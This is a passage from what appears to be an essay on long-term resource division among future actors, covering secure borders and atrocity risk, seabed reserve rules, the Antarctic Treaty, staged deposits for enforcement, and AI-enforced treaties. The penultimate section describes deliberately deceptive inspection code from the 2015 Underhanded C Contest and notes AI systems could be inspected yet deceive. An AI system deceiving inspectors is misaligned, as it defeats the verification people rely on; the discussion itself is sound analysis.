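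Assadi's bound concerns whether the world as a whole develops in a direction people would choose, so a judge can't use it to work out a particular actor's odds. If racers claim 1,001 of the 1,002 units, the result may be an evolutionary future even though the restrained actor is perfectly secure.

### What else secure borders protect

Borders that protect a peaceful community also protect a government that tortures its own people. Between 1.5 and 2 million people had died under the Khmer Rouge when Vietnam invaded Cambodia in December 1978. Vietnam took the capital within two weeks and ended the regime's rule. It invaded largely because of attacks across its border, but the invasion still ended most of the killing. If Cambodia's borders had been impregnable, the regime could have continued.

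Advanced technology could remove the other main danger to such a regime, revolt. MacAskill points out that a future dictator might design its subjects to support it, and would then not need to watch or threaten them.

Having more secure owners also raises the chance that at least one commits an extreme atrocity. If 1,000 independent societies each have a 0.1% chance of doing so, there is a 63% chance that at least one will. Stone expects something similar among billions of star systems, some of which might create digital beings to make them suffer. Ending competition would not remove this risk, and Tomasik thinks it probably would not end suffering.

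Outsiders could still take in refugees and refuse to trade. They would have much more influence before a claim became permanent, when they could refuse to recognize it without inspections and a right to leave. A restrained actor would have to accept the same conditions, and a hostile neighbor could use an inspection as an excuse to interfere. The actor has to decide how much of its own security it would risk to prevent cruelty elsewhere.

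### Limiting expansion without giving up a share

An agreement can reserve part of what nobody owns for actors that are not ready to claim it. In the example, reserving 501 units for the restrained actor would preserve its share and leave its rival with only 501. With a k of 20, the restrained actor could protect itself by developing about 26 of its units, and it could leave the other 475 alone if it could guard them.

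The law of the seabed already contains a version of this. To explore international waters for metal-bearing nodules, a company from a rich country has to propose two areas of equal estimated value, and an international authority reserves one of them for developing countries. But mining takes money and equipment that small countries lack. Nauru and Tonga sponsored exploration of reserved areas by subsidiaries of a Canadian firm, The Metals Company. In April 2025 the firm's American subsidiary applied for a mining permit from the United States, which never joined the convention behind these rules. A reserved share is therefore worth much more when its owner can develop it, and when the owner's strongest neighbors have agreed to respect it.

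Actors can also agree to make no claims for a time. The Antarctic Treaty of 1959 bans new territorial claims while it is in force, without settling the older ones. Delay gives people time to think about what they want and to learn whether defense has the advantage, but it also lets a faster-growing actor pull ahead. If two actors start with equal wealth and one grows at 3% a year and the other at 1%, the first is about 7.1 times as wealthy after a century. If they then bid for the unclaimed resources in proportion to their wealth, the first gets 88% of them. A restrained actor should therefore agree on the shares before the delay begins.

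A treaty that divides resources still needs a way to stop the parties from breaking it. In Assadi's example, two countries agree that the first would have a 60% chance of winning a war between them. They could divide the disputed resources 60 to 40 and avoid fighting, but the first country would then be stronger and might demand more.

One remedy is for each side to deposit something valuable that it loses if it cheats. The political scientist Jon Hovi and his colleagues proposed this for climate treaties, and Assadi suggests that it could work for peace treaties too. In the example, deposits can't secure the whole prize at once, because each actor has only one unit to lose and could gain 500 by cheating. The two could instead open the unclaimed resources in stages, each depositing half of what it owns before each stage. If each stage is small enough that neither could gain more by seizing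 the other's share than it would lose from its deposit, their holdings can grow by half at every stage, and they would divide all 1,000 units in 16 stages. They would need somebody trustworthy to hold the deposits, and each would have to be able to keep the later stages closed.

AI systems might eventually enforce a treaty directly. MacAskill imagines two countries agreeing that all their military and police AI will obey it, and that each can examine the other's systems. Present methods are not good enough for this, and even ordinary software can be written to deceive an inspector. In 2015 the Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write code for checking nuclear warheads that looked legitimate but could secretly help one side cheat. As Assadi recounts, the winning program could count an object with very little nuclear material as a genuine warhead, so a country could claim credit for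 dismantling weapons it had kept.

Lukas Finnveden pointed out to Assadi that the problem would arise again whenever civilizations from different planets met. A treaty binds only those who signed it, so a restrained civilization that had divided its own region peacefully would need enough strength to hold it against outsiders.
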